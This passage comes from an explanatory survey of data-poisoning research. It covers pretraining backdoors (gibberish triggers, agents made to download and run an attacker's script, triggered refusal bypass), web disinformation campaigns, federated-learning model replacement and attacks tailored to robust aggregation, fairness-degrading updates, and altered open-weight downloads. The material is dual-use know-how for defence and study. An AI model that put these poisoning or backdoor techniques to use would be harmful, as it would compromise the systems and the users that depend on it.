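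Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues call this a denial-of-service attack. To measure it, they gave each model 300 opening passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations:

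perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln p(wₜ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the continuation, and p(wₜ) is the probability a language model assigns to token t given the preceding tokens. Random text contains many improbable tokens, so its perplexity is high. The passages without the trigger served as controls. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

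The increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training across model sizes, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training data and how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach a 0.1% share, the rate assumed in earlier experiments.

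| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, so the attacker's work is the same for the largest model as for the smallest. If it needed a fixed percentage of the training data, the work would grow almost 22-fold. A larger web crawl also gives the attacker more places to plant the documents.

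However, the estimate of 190,000 pages combines two experiments that used very different text, and 250 poisoned documents are not equivalent to 250 comments. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words and contained readable sentences. Long strings of random characters might get through the filters much less often than those comments did.

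### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues ran less compute-intensive tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from a halfway point and added text that switched from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The attack was less efficient when each training batch contained more poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and putting more poisoned examples in each batch spreads the same number over fewer steps.

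They also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate hardly depended on their size. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the share needed falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide to dataset sizes they did not test. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes to make it switch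 to German over 80% of the time.

The order of the data matters too. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, later clean examples eventually removed the backdoor. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments on small open-weight models in which diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data could strengthen its effect.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

Gibberish is a nuisance that users notice at once. An attacker who wanted a model to cause harm would need the backdoor to survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test that training realistically, but in a small simulation they fine-tuned poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Up to 100 such examples cut the German backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

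In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four attacks on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, then trained the models further on example answers and human preferences. Three attacks still had a measurable effect after this further training. One made the models produce gibberish, another made them repeat private text from their instructions, and the third, which needed no trigger, made them favour one product over another or state false facts. The fourth attack, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned.

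The strongest evidence for a harmful backdoor comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, so a single backdoor could later copy, change or delete private files, which would put confidentiality, integrity and availability at risk.

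Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent read. The other was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an employee's ordinary request without further action by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then trained the models further on clean example answers, preferences and command-line tasks. They ran the agent 32 times on each test request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

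| Model size (parameters) | Success with the folder name | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries raises these figures. If all requests were equally likely to trigger the command, a success rate of 92.7% would correspond to the agent issuing it in only about 8% of individual attempts. That could still be enough for an attacker, because a deployed agent handles many requests and the script has to run only once.

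The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned text. In one version, each document was a sample conversation in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. In the other, documents such as changelogs and forum answers stated as a fact that the trigger called for the command. After all the training, the success rate with the folder name at the largest size was 3.2% for the sample conversations and 92.7% for the statements of fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces a learned style of reply more easily than a learned fact. The statements of fact are also harder to filter because they resemble ordinary documentation.

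This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker would have to plant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the folder name with 2,500 documents. They also trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so their results do not show whether the number of documents needed for a harmful action stays constant as datasets grow.

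Graf and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size when they tried to change models' opinions. They poisoned models with short texts that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models rated the answer favouring the attacker's choice as more probable. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, a 0.1% poisoning rate raised this share from 52.5% to 71.5%. Further training on clean example answers lowered it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the original shift after clean training.

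The two experiments differed in the behaviour they planted, the text they used and how they measured success, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Graf and colleagues' texts were mostly sample questions and answers, a form that also worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. Still, neither developers nor attackers can be sure whether later training will remove the poison.

Evidence about the largest models is missing, as none of these pre-training experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) cites work by Bowen and colleagues in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned backdoors more easily than one with 1.5 billion, but they poisoned data used in later training, not web text. Commercial developers also filter their data and train their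 models in ways that outsiders can't reproduce.

Because clean training data is hard to guarantee, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. The operator does not need to know the trigger, because the attack has to end in a command that the operator can block.

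### Accuracy on ordinary text

The backdoors barely affected ordinary performance. On general benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Poisoned Pythia models also scored about the same as before. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama fell from 95% to 75% on one set of easy science questions, but the fine-tuning itself caused the loss, since the same fine-tuning without poison lowered accuracy to 50%.

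Making a model worse at everything is a different task. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison increased a model's perplexity on clean text, using higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies. The increase roughly followed a power law:

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

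In this formula ε is the poisoning rate, and C and the exponent a are constants fitted to the data. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and they varied with the model's size and the length of its training. On simple grounds one might expect a to equal 2. Training moves a model to a point where its loss is lowest, a small amount of poison shifts the parameters from that point by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss nearby rises with the square of the distance. If a were 2, cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth.

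Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. Limiting the influence of these examples loses some of that information, but giving them more weight lets poison do more harm. With the best compromise, the damage is proportional to the amount of poison raised to the power q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and to the power 2 − 2/q when data is far more plentiful. A larger q means that extreme values are rarer. If q is 4, cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. Small doses would therefore do more general damage than the simple argument predicts. The link between this model and real language models is still a hypothesis.

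### Treatment of groups

Abbas and colleagues tested whether poisoned fine-tuning could make a model give toxic replies to speakers of a dialect. They wrote prompts in African American Vernacular English and paired them with toxic replies based on ten racial stereotypes. They mixed these pairs into 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Then they asked the models the same questions in the dialect and in Standard American English, and scored the replies with an automatic toxicity classifier.

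Poisoning 1% of the examples, about 40 in the smaller dataset, made replies to prompts in the dialect markedly more toxic, while replies to standard English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the larger model. The dialect acts as a trigger, so its speakers activate the poisoned behaviour just by writing as they usually do. A test that used only standard English would miss most of the harm.

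Nobody has shown the same effect with poisoned web text. The pre-training experiments described above measured gibberish, commands, opinions and overall perplexity, and did not compare how the models treated different groups of people. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker could use the writing style of a socio-economic group as a trigger, but did not test this. It is unknown whether such a backdoor would need 250 documents or many more, and whether it would survive later training.

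Speakers of less common languages may face a higher risk from poisoning. Carlini and colleagues found that many smaller Wikipedias are easier to poison, and multilingual datasets often rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English datasets do. Graf and colleagues add that an attacker could produce a larger share of the web text in a language that has little of it. Both groups considered the opportunity for an attack, but neither trained a model in such a language and measured whether it served those speakers worse.

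### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a group of activists launched Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to help sabotage AI models. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), site owners add links to specially made pages of incorrect or harmful information, and the software that collects training data follows the links. About a week after the launch, Futurism reported that the group's members worked for major US AI companies, relying on an anonymous source who had spoken to the technology site The Register.

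The intent is unusually clear because the organisers announced it. Those early reports could not include a measured effect because a developer would first have to collect the pages, keep them after filtering and train a model on them. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that filtering would remove much of this material, although they tested comments rather than whole pages.

The reasoning behind Poison Fountain goes further than the evidence supports. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes The Register, which traced the idea to the October 2025 experiment and summarised that experiment as proof that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". The experiment's 250 documents degraded quality only when the trigger appeared. Poison Fountain is meant to damage models for everyone, which makes it an attempted availability attack. The measurements by Halder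 and colleagues are therefore more relevant, and they do not suggest that a few hundred pages would noticeably harm a model trained on billions.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published over 3.6 million articles a year. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* quotes the project as saying that the sites had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. The project inferred that the operators were writing more for AI systems than for people, which is reasonable, though careless automation could produce the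 same kind of site.

Some of the material has reached sites that developers use for training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counts 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost half were on Russian-language pages and another 580 were on Ukrainian ones. A link makes the network more visible, but a Wikipedia snapshot doesn't include the linked article.

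The best-known measurement of the network's effect on chatbots comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, on 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder. Questions about those stories are a severe test because reliable outlets may have published little about them. The result is weak evidence of how often the network's claims appear in answers to ordinary questions.

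It also doesn't establish that anyone poisoned a model's training. Several of these chatbots can search the web, and NewsGuard, quoted by Meduza (2025), described the network as infiltrating their "retrieved data". That suggests the chatbots found the network's text through live search, which doesn't affect a model's training.

A journalist's experiment shows how quickly chatbots can pick up a false claim through web search. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes writing a web page about the best hot-dog-eating technology reporters, all of it invented. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Although the post's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because it appeared far too recently to have been included in a new round of pre-training.

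To find out whether the Pravda network has affected training, a tester could ask the same questions with web search switched off. If the false claims persisted, the tester could compare models whose training data ended before the network expanded with models trained later. The tester would still have to rule out other sources, because the network copies stories that Russian state media have already published.

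## Federated learning corrupted by its own participants

A participant in federated learning sends changes to the model directly, whereas someone who plants text on the web has to wait for a developer to collect it. The server accepts the participant's changes without seeing the data behind them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses federated learning to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, Apple to train speech recognition for Siri, and WeBank to train models of credit risk. Hospitals can use it to learn from one another's patients without exchanging records.

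### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, each with four steps:

1. The server picks some of the participants, usually at random, and sends them the current model.
2. Each of them trains the model further on its own data.
3. Each sends back an update, the difference between its new model and the one it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

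Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step as

G(new) = G + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

Here G is the shared model, Lᵢ is the model participant i trained, n is the number of participants, and η sets how far the server moves G in each round. The sum runs over the m participants picked for the round. If η equals n/m, the new shared model is the average of the m participants' models. Many systems give more weight to participants with more data.

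### Replacing the shared model

Averaging places no limit on the size of a single contribution. Suppose a model has one weight, currently 0.50, and the server averages the models of ten participants. An attacker wants the weight to be 0.90. Late in training, honest participants barely change the model, so the other nine submit values close to 0.50. The attacker multiplies the desired change by ten:

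submission = 10 × (0.90 − 0.50) + 0.50 = 4.50

The server then computes (9 × 0.50 + 4.50) / 10 = 0.90, the value the attacker wanted. If the honest participants had each raised the weight to 0.52, the result would have been 0.918, so the attack is less precise while the model is still learning quickly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement and applied it to every weight at once. The attacker first trains a complete model that does the ordinary task well but contains a backdoor, then multiplies its difference from the shared model by n/η, which is ten in the example. An attacker who doesn't know this factor can raise it each round until the backdoor works in the shared model.

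In one experiment, 100 participants trained an image classifier, with ten picked per round. A backdoor made the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. A single malicious update immediately raised the attack's success rate to almost 100%, without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training. It tended to last longer when the attacker attacked late in training and when the triggering feature was rare in other participants' data.

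The other experiment trained a word predictor on posts from about 80,000 Reddit users, and the attacker wanted it to complete a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word. Controlling eight participants was enough for an average success rate of 50%. An attacker who poisoned only the participants' data, without scaling the updates, needed to control far more participants. The number is 400 in the paper's introduction but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in its results section.

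A server could look for suspiciously large updates, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training that kept the malicious model close to what a detector would consider normal. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects participants' privacy by revealing only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot inspect individual contributions. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as an attack that can be highly effective but is less realistic than inserting a backdoor over many rounds.

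### Averages that resist outliers

Suppose ten participants submit these values for the weight that stands at 0.50:

0.47, 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.70, 4.50

The attacker sent 4.50, and an honest clinic whose patients differ from everyone else's sent 0.70. The table shows how the main defences would treat both values.

| Rule | How the server combines the values | New weight | Effect on the clinic |
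|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds them and divides by ten | 0.92 | Counts in full |
| Size limit of 0.05 | Shortens any larger change to 0.05, then averages | 0.51 | Change cut from 0.20 to 0.05 |
| Median | Takes the midpoint of the two middle values | 0.505 | Would have the same effect at 0.52 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | Drops 0.47 and 4.50, averages the rest | 0.529 | Counts in full |
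| Trimmed mean, two from each end | Also drops 0.48 and 0.70 | 0.508 | Dropped |
| Krum | Selects the value closest to its neighbours | 0.50 | Ignored |

In a real model, norm-bounding (also called clipping) has the server measure the size of a participant's update across all weights. If it exceeds the limit, the server shrinks the update without changing its direction. The median and trimmed mean instead treat each weight separately.

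Krum compares whole models. For each one, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of models submitted and f is the number of attackers the server is meant to withstand. The model with the lowest total becomes the new shared model. In the example, with f set at one, the server uses the seven nearest values. A participant who submitted 0.50 has a total of 0.0028, the clinic has 0.27 and the attacker has about 110. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring models.

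These aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that switching from averaging to a median lowered their word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. Krum and the median also require access to individual contributions, which secure aggregation hides. Krum can also make a backdoor easier to plant, because the attacker only has to submit a model very close to the current one. If Krum selects that model, it replaces the shared model without any scaling.

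### Updates shaped to the defence

Attackers can design attacks around a robust aggregation rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, showed how to lower accuracy under several of these rules. In each round, their attacker estimates whether each weight would rise or fall without an attack, then pushes it the other way as far as the rule allows.

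An attacker can bias the trimmed mean by submitting values just outside the honest range. Suppose a weight is 0.50, eight honest participants submit 0.51, 0.52 and so on up to 0.58, and two compromised ones submit 0.50. The server drops the two lowest and two highest values, which removes both malicious values but also the two highest honest ones, and the average of the rest is 0.535. If the compromised participants had submitted the honest average, 0.545, the result would have been 0.545. The attack therefore cancels more than a fifth of the progress in that round, even though the server discards every malicious value. The attacker does this for all the weights in every round, and the errors accumulate.

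To attack Krum, the attacker starts with a large step in the wrong direction and halves it until Krum would select the resulting model. The other compromised participants submit nearly identical models, so the malicious one has close neighbours and therefore the low score that Krum selects for.

Fang and colleagues simulated an attacker who controlled 20 of 100 devices. The table gives neural networks' error rates on test images of digits, test images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, and breast-cancer records. The attacker in the last column saw only the data and models on the compromised devices. The flipped-labels column shows simple data poisoning on the same devices for comparison.

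| Data | Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Tailored updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Digits | Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Digits | Median | 6% | 16% | 28% |
| Colorectal tissue | Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% |
| Colorectal tissue | Trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% |
| Colorectal tissue | Median | 17% | 17% | 57% |
| Breast cancer | Krum | 3% | 14% | 17% |
| Breast cancer | Trimmed mean | 2% | 5% | 14% |
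| Breast cancer | Median | 3% | 4% | 17% |

The server was given the exact number of devices the attacker controlled, information a real server would lack. Fang and colleagues also tried rejecting updates that worsened results on a separate validation set, much as RONI rejects harmful messages from a spam filter's training data. The better of their two versions stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean but not the one designed for Krum.

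### Honest participants who look like attackers

The clinic in the example loses influence under most of the defences because its data are unusual. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tested whether this happens in practice. They studied backdoors triggered by rare but natural inputs, which they call edge cases. In one test, the attacker taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The standard training images contained no Southwest planes, so honest participants had no data to correct the error.

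Wang and colleagues then gave ten honest participants some of the Southwest images, correctly labelled. Training on these images could have removed the backdoor, but Krum never selected a model from any of the ten during training. Multi-Krum did so only when several of them happened to take part in the same round.

The researchers measured unfairness by dividing the model's accuracy on the worst-served participant's data by its accuracy on the best-served participant's, so a ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. This time 90 participants had similar data, but one honest participant also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. With Krum, the attacker failed, but the server also rejected the honest participant's updates, and the shared model classified the WOW planes poorly. Without Krum, the ratio was closer to 1, but the backdoor succeeded.

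A system that uses Krum could exclude unusual honest participants and still admit an attacker. The attacker in the test above had poisoned only local data. When Wang and colleagues let the attacker control training and keep each update within a size limit, the backdoor got past all five defences they tested, including Krum and clipping.

The experiment used airline liveries as a stand-in for human minorities and did not measure how the model treated any group of people. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used real medical data: heart-disease records from four hospitals, breast-cancer records from six regions and skin images from six centres. On the heart data, the median, the trimmed mean and two similar rules gave the least influence to the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, which held 6% of the records. On the other two datasets, they tended to discount larger institutions.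 Influence depended on how far an institution's updates lay from the rest, so size alone would be a poor guide to which institutions lose influence.

Weighting each hospital by the amount of data it holds creates a different problem when one hospital holds most of the data. A weighted median is the value with half the total weight on either side, so a hospital with more than half the weight always sets the result. One hospital held 53.4% of the skin images, so the median would offer no protection if someone compromised that hospital.

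Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed to avoid the conflict by letting each participant keep a personal model as well as the shared one. Participant k chooses the personal model v that minimises

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w‖²

Here Fₖ is the loss on the participant's own data, w is the shared model, and λ sets how strongly the personal model is pulled toward the shared one. If λ is zero, the participant learns alone, and if it is very large, everyone uses the shared model. Suppose a weight of 0.70 best fits the unusual clinic's own data, and an attacker has moved the shared weight to 0.90. With the loss ½(v − 0.70)², the clinic's personal weight v would be 0.80 if λ were 1, and about 0.72 if λ were 0.1.

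Li and colleagues compared Ditto with a fair-training method that gives more influence to participants with high losses. The table shows average accuracy for honest participants on a handwriting dataset, with the standard deviation between them in brackets. A smaller deviation means that accuracy is more equal across these participants.

| Attack and share of participants | Shared model | Fair-training method | Each alone | Ditto |
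|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% (11) | 80.9% (11) | 62.8% (15) | 83.4% (9) |
| Random labels, 50% | 72.7% (12) | 56.2% (13) | 62.7% (14) | 76.2% (11) |
| Random updates, 50% | 70.3% (14) | 33.6% (12) | 62.7% (14) | 70.0% (15) |
| Model replacement, 20% | 31.4% (13) | 29.9% (11) | 62.0% (14) | 61.3% (13) |

The fair-training method did worst under every attack, because it gives more influence to participants with high losses, and corrupted participants have high losses too. Chang and colleagues found a similar weakness in fairness constraints on ordinary classifiers. Ditto kept much more of its accuracy, but under model replacement it did no better than devices training alone, so honest participants gained nothing from cooperating. The experiment also assumed that each device could tell when an attack was strong and lower λ in response. Li and colleagues left the study of backdoors such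 as Wang's for later work.

### Updates that worsen group bias

Ditto's measure of fairness compares participants, and equal accuracy across hospitals can coexist with unequal treatment of men and women within each of them. Meerza and Liu (2024), in *EAB-FL*, designed a model-poisoning attack on fairness between demographic groups. The attacker controls some devices, knows the shared model, and does not know which defence the server uses. On each compromised device, the attack has three stages:

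1. Train the model honestly on the local data.
2. Score the local examples from the privileged group by how much training on them would help or harm accuracy for the targeted group, and keep the most harmful.
3. Find the neurons that contribute little to correct predictions for the privileged group, and retrain mainly those on the harmful examples.

The third stage uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through the network and gives each neuron a share of the credit. The attacker then minimises

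loss on the harmful examples + γ · Σ h · (Δθ)² + ρ · ‖θ(poisoned) − θ(honest)‖

Here Δθ is the change to a parameter and h is its relevance, so the second term penalizes changes to neurons that the privileged group depends on. The third term keeps the malicious update close to the honest one from the first stage, so that it does not stand out. The constants γ and ρ set the strength of the two penalties. The attacker never alters a training record, so checking the data would not reveal the attack.

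Meerza and Liu tested the attack on three datasets. The protected attribute was gender in CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, and race in the Adult income records and the UTK Faces photographs. The table shows results before and after the attack for plain averaging and for FairFed, which adjusts participants' weights to make the shared model fairer.

| Dataset and training method | Gap in true-positive rates | Demographic parity measure | Accuracy |
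|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, averaging | 23 → 41 points | 21 → 43 points | 91% → 88% |
| CelebA, FairFed | 16 → 31 points | 16 → 26 points | 87% → 84% |
| Adult, averaging | 25 → 41 points | 27 → 44 points | 83% → 80% |
| Adult, FairFed | 18 → 29 points | 19 → 30 points | 80% → 78% |
| UTK Faces, averaging | 24 → 38 points | 22 → 34 points | 87% → 84% |
| UTK Faces, FairFed | 17 → 28 points | 15 → 28 points | 82% → 76% |

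The parity measure in their formula compares one group's rate of positive predictions with the rate for everyone, so the difference between the two groups would be larger still. FairFed kept the gaps smaller than averaging did, but a model trained with it under attack was still less fair than an unprotected, unattacked model. Versions of the biased-record attacks that researchers had designed for ordinary training barely widened the gaps on CelebA and reduced accuracy more.

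Robust aggregation helped only a little. On CelebA, the gap in true-positive rates stayed above 30 points in most tests with Krum and above 35 with a defence that limits the size of updates. Two detectors designed to find dissimilar models missed the attack because its third stage had kept the updates similar.

An operator with no clean model for comparison could easily miss a loss of two or three points of accuracy. But the attacker in these tests controlled a large share of the devices. The results table lists a 10% chance that each participating device is malicious for CelebA and 20% for the other datasets, while the text gives 30% for the same CelebA results.

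*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that one malicious participant can be enough to bias the shared model. The participant trains its own model to increase a fairness loss, based on measures such as demographic parity and equalised odds, while keeping overall accuracy steady. The attack increased bias by up to 90%, even when all participants had similar data. If this is a relative increase, a 10-point gap would have become 19 points. According to *Fairis*, the attack's designers found that FairFed did not contain it. One participant can also be a large share of a small federation, so the result is weak evidence about systems with millions of phones.

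### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, argue that most research on these attacks assumes the attacker controls far too many participants. Earlier studies set the share at 20–50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% a practical maximum for an attacker who only poisons data on devices, and 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and rewrites their updates.

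Their argument is mostly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and modify them, rent a network of hacked devices, or compromise a popular app. Controlling 0.01% of a billion installations would take 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at that price. A skilled team would then have to keep the malicious code working as the app changed, while avoiding Android's security checks. The same team could make money more directly from stolen passwords or ransomware. Someone with enough inside access to control a tenth of all devices could probably control the server too.

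The server also picks only a few participants per round, so most rounds contain no attacker. In simulations with at least 1,000 participants, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks meant to lower general accuracy. With plain averaging and 0.1% of participants poisoning their data, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on one set of photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. Model poisoning by 0.01% of participants lowered accuracy further, to 82.9% on the photographs and 76.4% on the shopping records. The paper gives conflicting figures for the loss from model poisoning on a third dataset, of handwriting, with ten points in the introduction and about two in a later section.

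Those losses are not trivial, but limiting the size of updates reduced them to less than one point. This worked about as well as Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and required much less computation. Capping the amount of data each device could contribute was also effective against data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make model poisoning unlikely in federations of banks or hospitals.

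Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, largely agree. They rebuilt well-known attacks under more realistic conditions, including random selection of participants and devices of different speeds. Several attacks that had seemed reliable became unstable, worked only on some datasets, or noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. Many attacks also assume a fixed number of attackers in every round. They calculate that if each round picks ten participants at random from a pool of 100, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten in any given round.

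Model replacement, however, can work with only one attacker in a round. The eight compromised participants among 80,000 in the word-prediction experiment were exactly 0.01%, the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. If the server picks 100 participants per round, the chance that it picks at least one of the eight is about 1% in a given round and 63% over 100 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues deliberately left out backdoors and did not measure fairness between groups. Their results therefore support relying on simple defences against a general loss of accuracy, but not against attacks that leave overall accuracy intact.

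A limit on the size of updates would stop the crude scaling in the one-weight example. Wang and colleagues got edge-case backdoors past such a limit, but their attacker took part in every tenth round. With ten participants per round, the attacker sent 1% of all updates, 100 times the practical maximum for model poisoning. The dispute is therefore unresolved for the case that matters most for fairness and security, a hidden backdoor or bias attack by very few participants against a server that uses such a limit.

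Later work has also questioned the assumption that using many attackers is expensive. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes a hybrid attacker who breaks into a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses its output to run many fake participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that a production system would keep out mass fake accounts, so the expense depends on how well the operator checks who joins. *BadSampler* (2024) instead presents an attack designed to work within the production limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

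The evidence for defences may also overstate how well they work. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) examined 50 defences and warns that some test datasets are so simple that a model trained on them resists poisoning even without a defence, which makes a defence look effective when it has done nothing. Operators have adopted few of these defences. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 offer no specific protection against poisoning.

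In a small consortium of four hospitals, one compromised hospital is 25% of the participants. Malkani points out that Krum needs at least five participants to withstand one attacker, and a related rule, Bulyan, needs seven. If two of the four hospitals are attackers, none of the robust rules in the study is valid. Contracts may deter sabotage, but they do not keep intruders out of a hospital's network, and a miscalibrated scanner can lead a hospital to send equally harmful updates by accident.

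Malkani also separated the damage done by an attack from the effect of losing the attacker's honest data, by comparing each attacked model with one trained without the attacking hospital. When the largest heart hospital turned malicious, losing its records lowered accuracy by 15.0–19.1 points under the unweighted robust rules, and the malicious updates changed the result by less than three points more. For the skin images, the missing data lowered accuracy by 7.5–10.4 points and the attack by another 2.3–3.8. Under rules that weighted centres by their data, the attack alone lowered accuracy by 16.1–25.1 points. A consortium that completely blocked its largest member's malicious updates would still have a much worse model, because it would no longer learn from that hospital's patients.

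## Downloaded models altered before use

In federated learning, the server dilutes an attacker's update by combining it with everyone else's, but someone who publishes an altered copy of a finished model controls every weight in it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, change them and upload the result. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, with the word "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Since all of them differ from the originals by design, a user cannot tell from changed weights alone whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

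### What a download contains

The largest part of a downloaded model is its weights, which are long lists of numbers. A configuration file specifies how many layers there are and how they connect, and other files specify how to split text into tokens. Some publishers also include their own program for running the model, and this program runs on the user's computer.

A file of model weights saved in Pickle, a Python format that researchers long used, can contain instructions that the computer runs as it opens the file. An attacker can use these instructions to steal passwords or install malware before anyone uses the model, and the model itself may work perfectly. The post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* notes that insecure formats like this have made such attacks fairly common.

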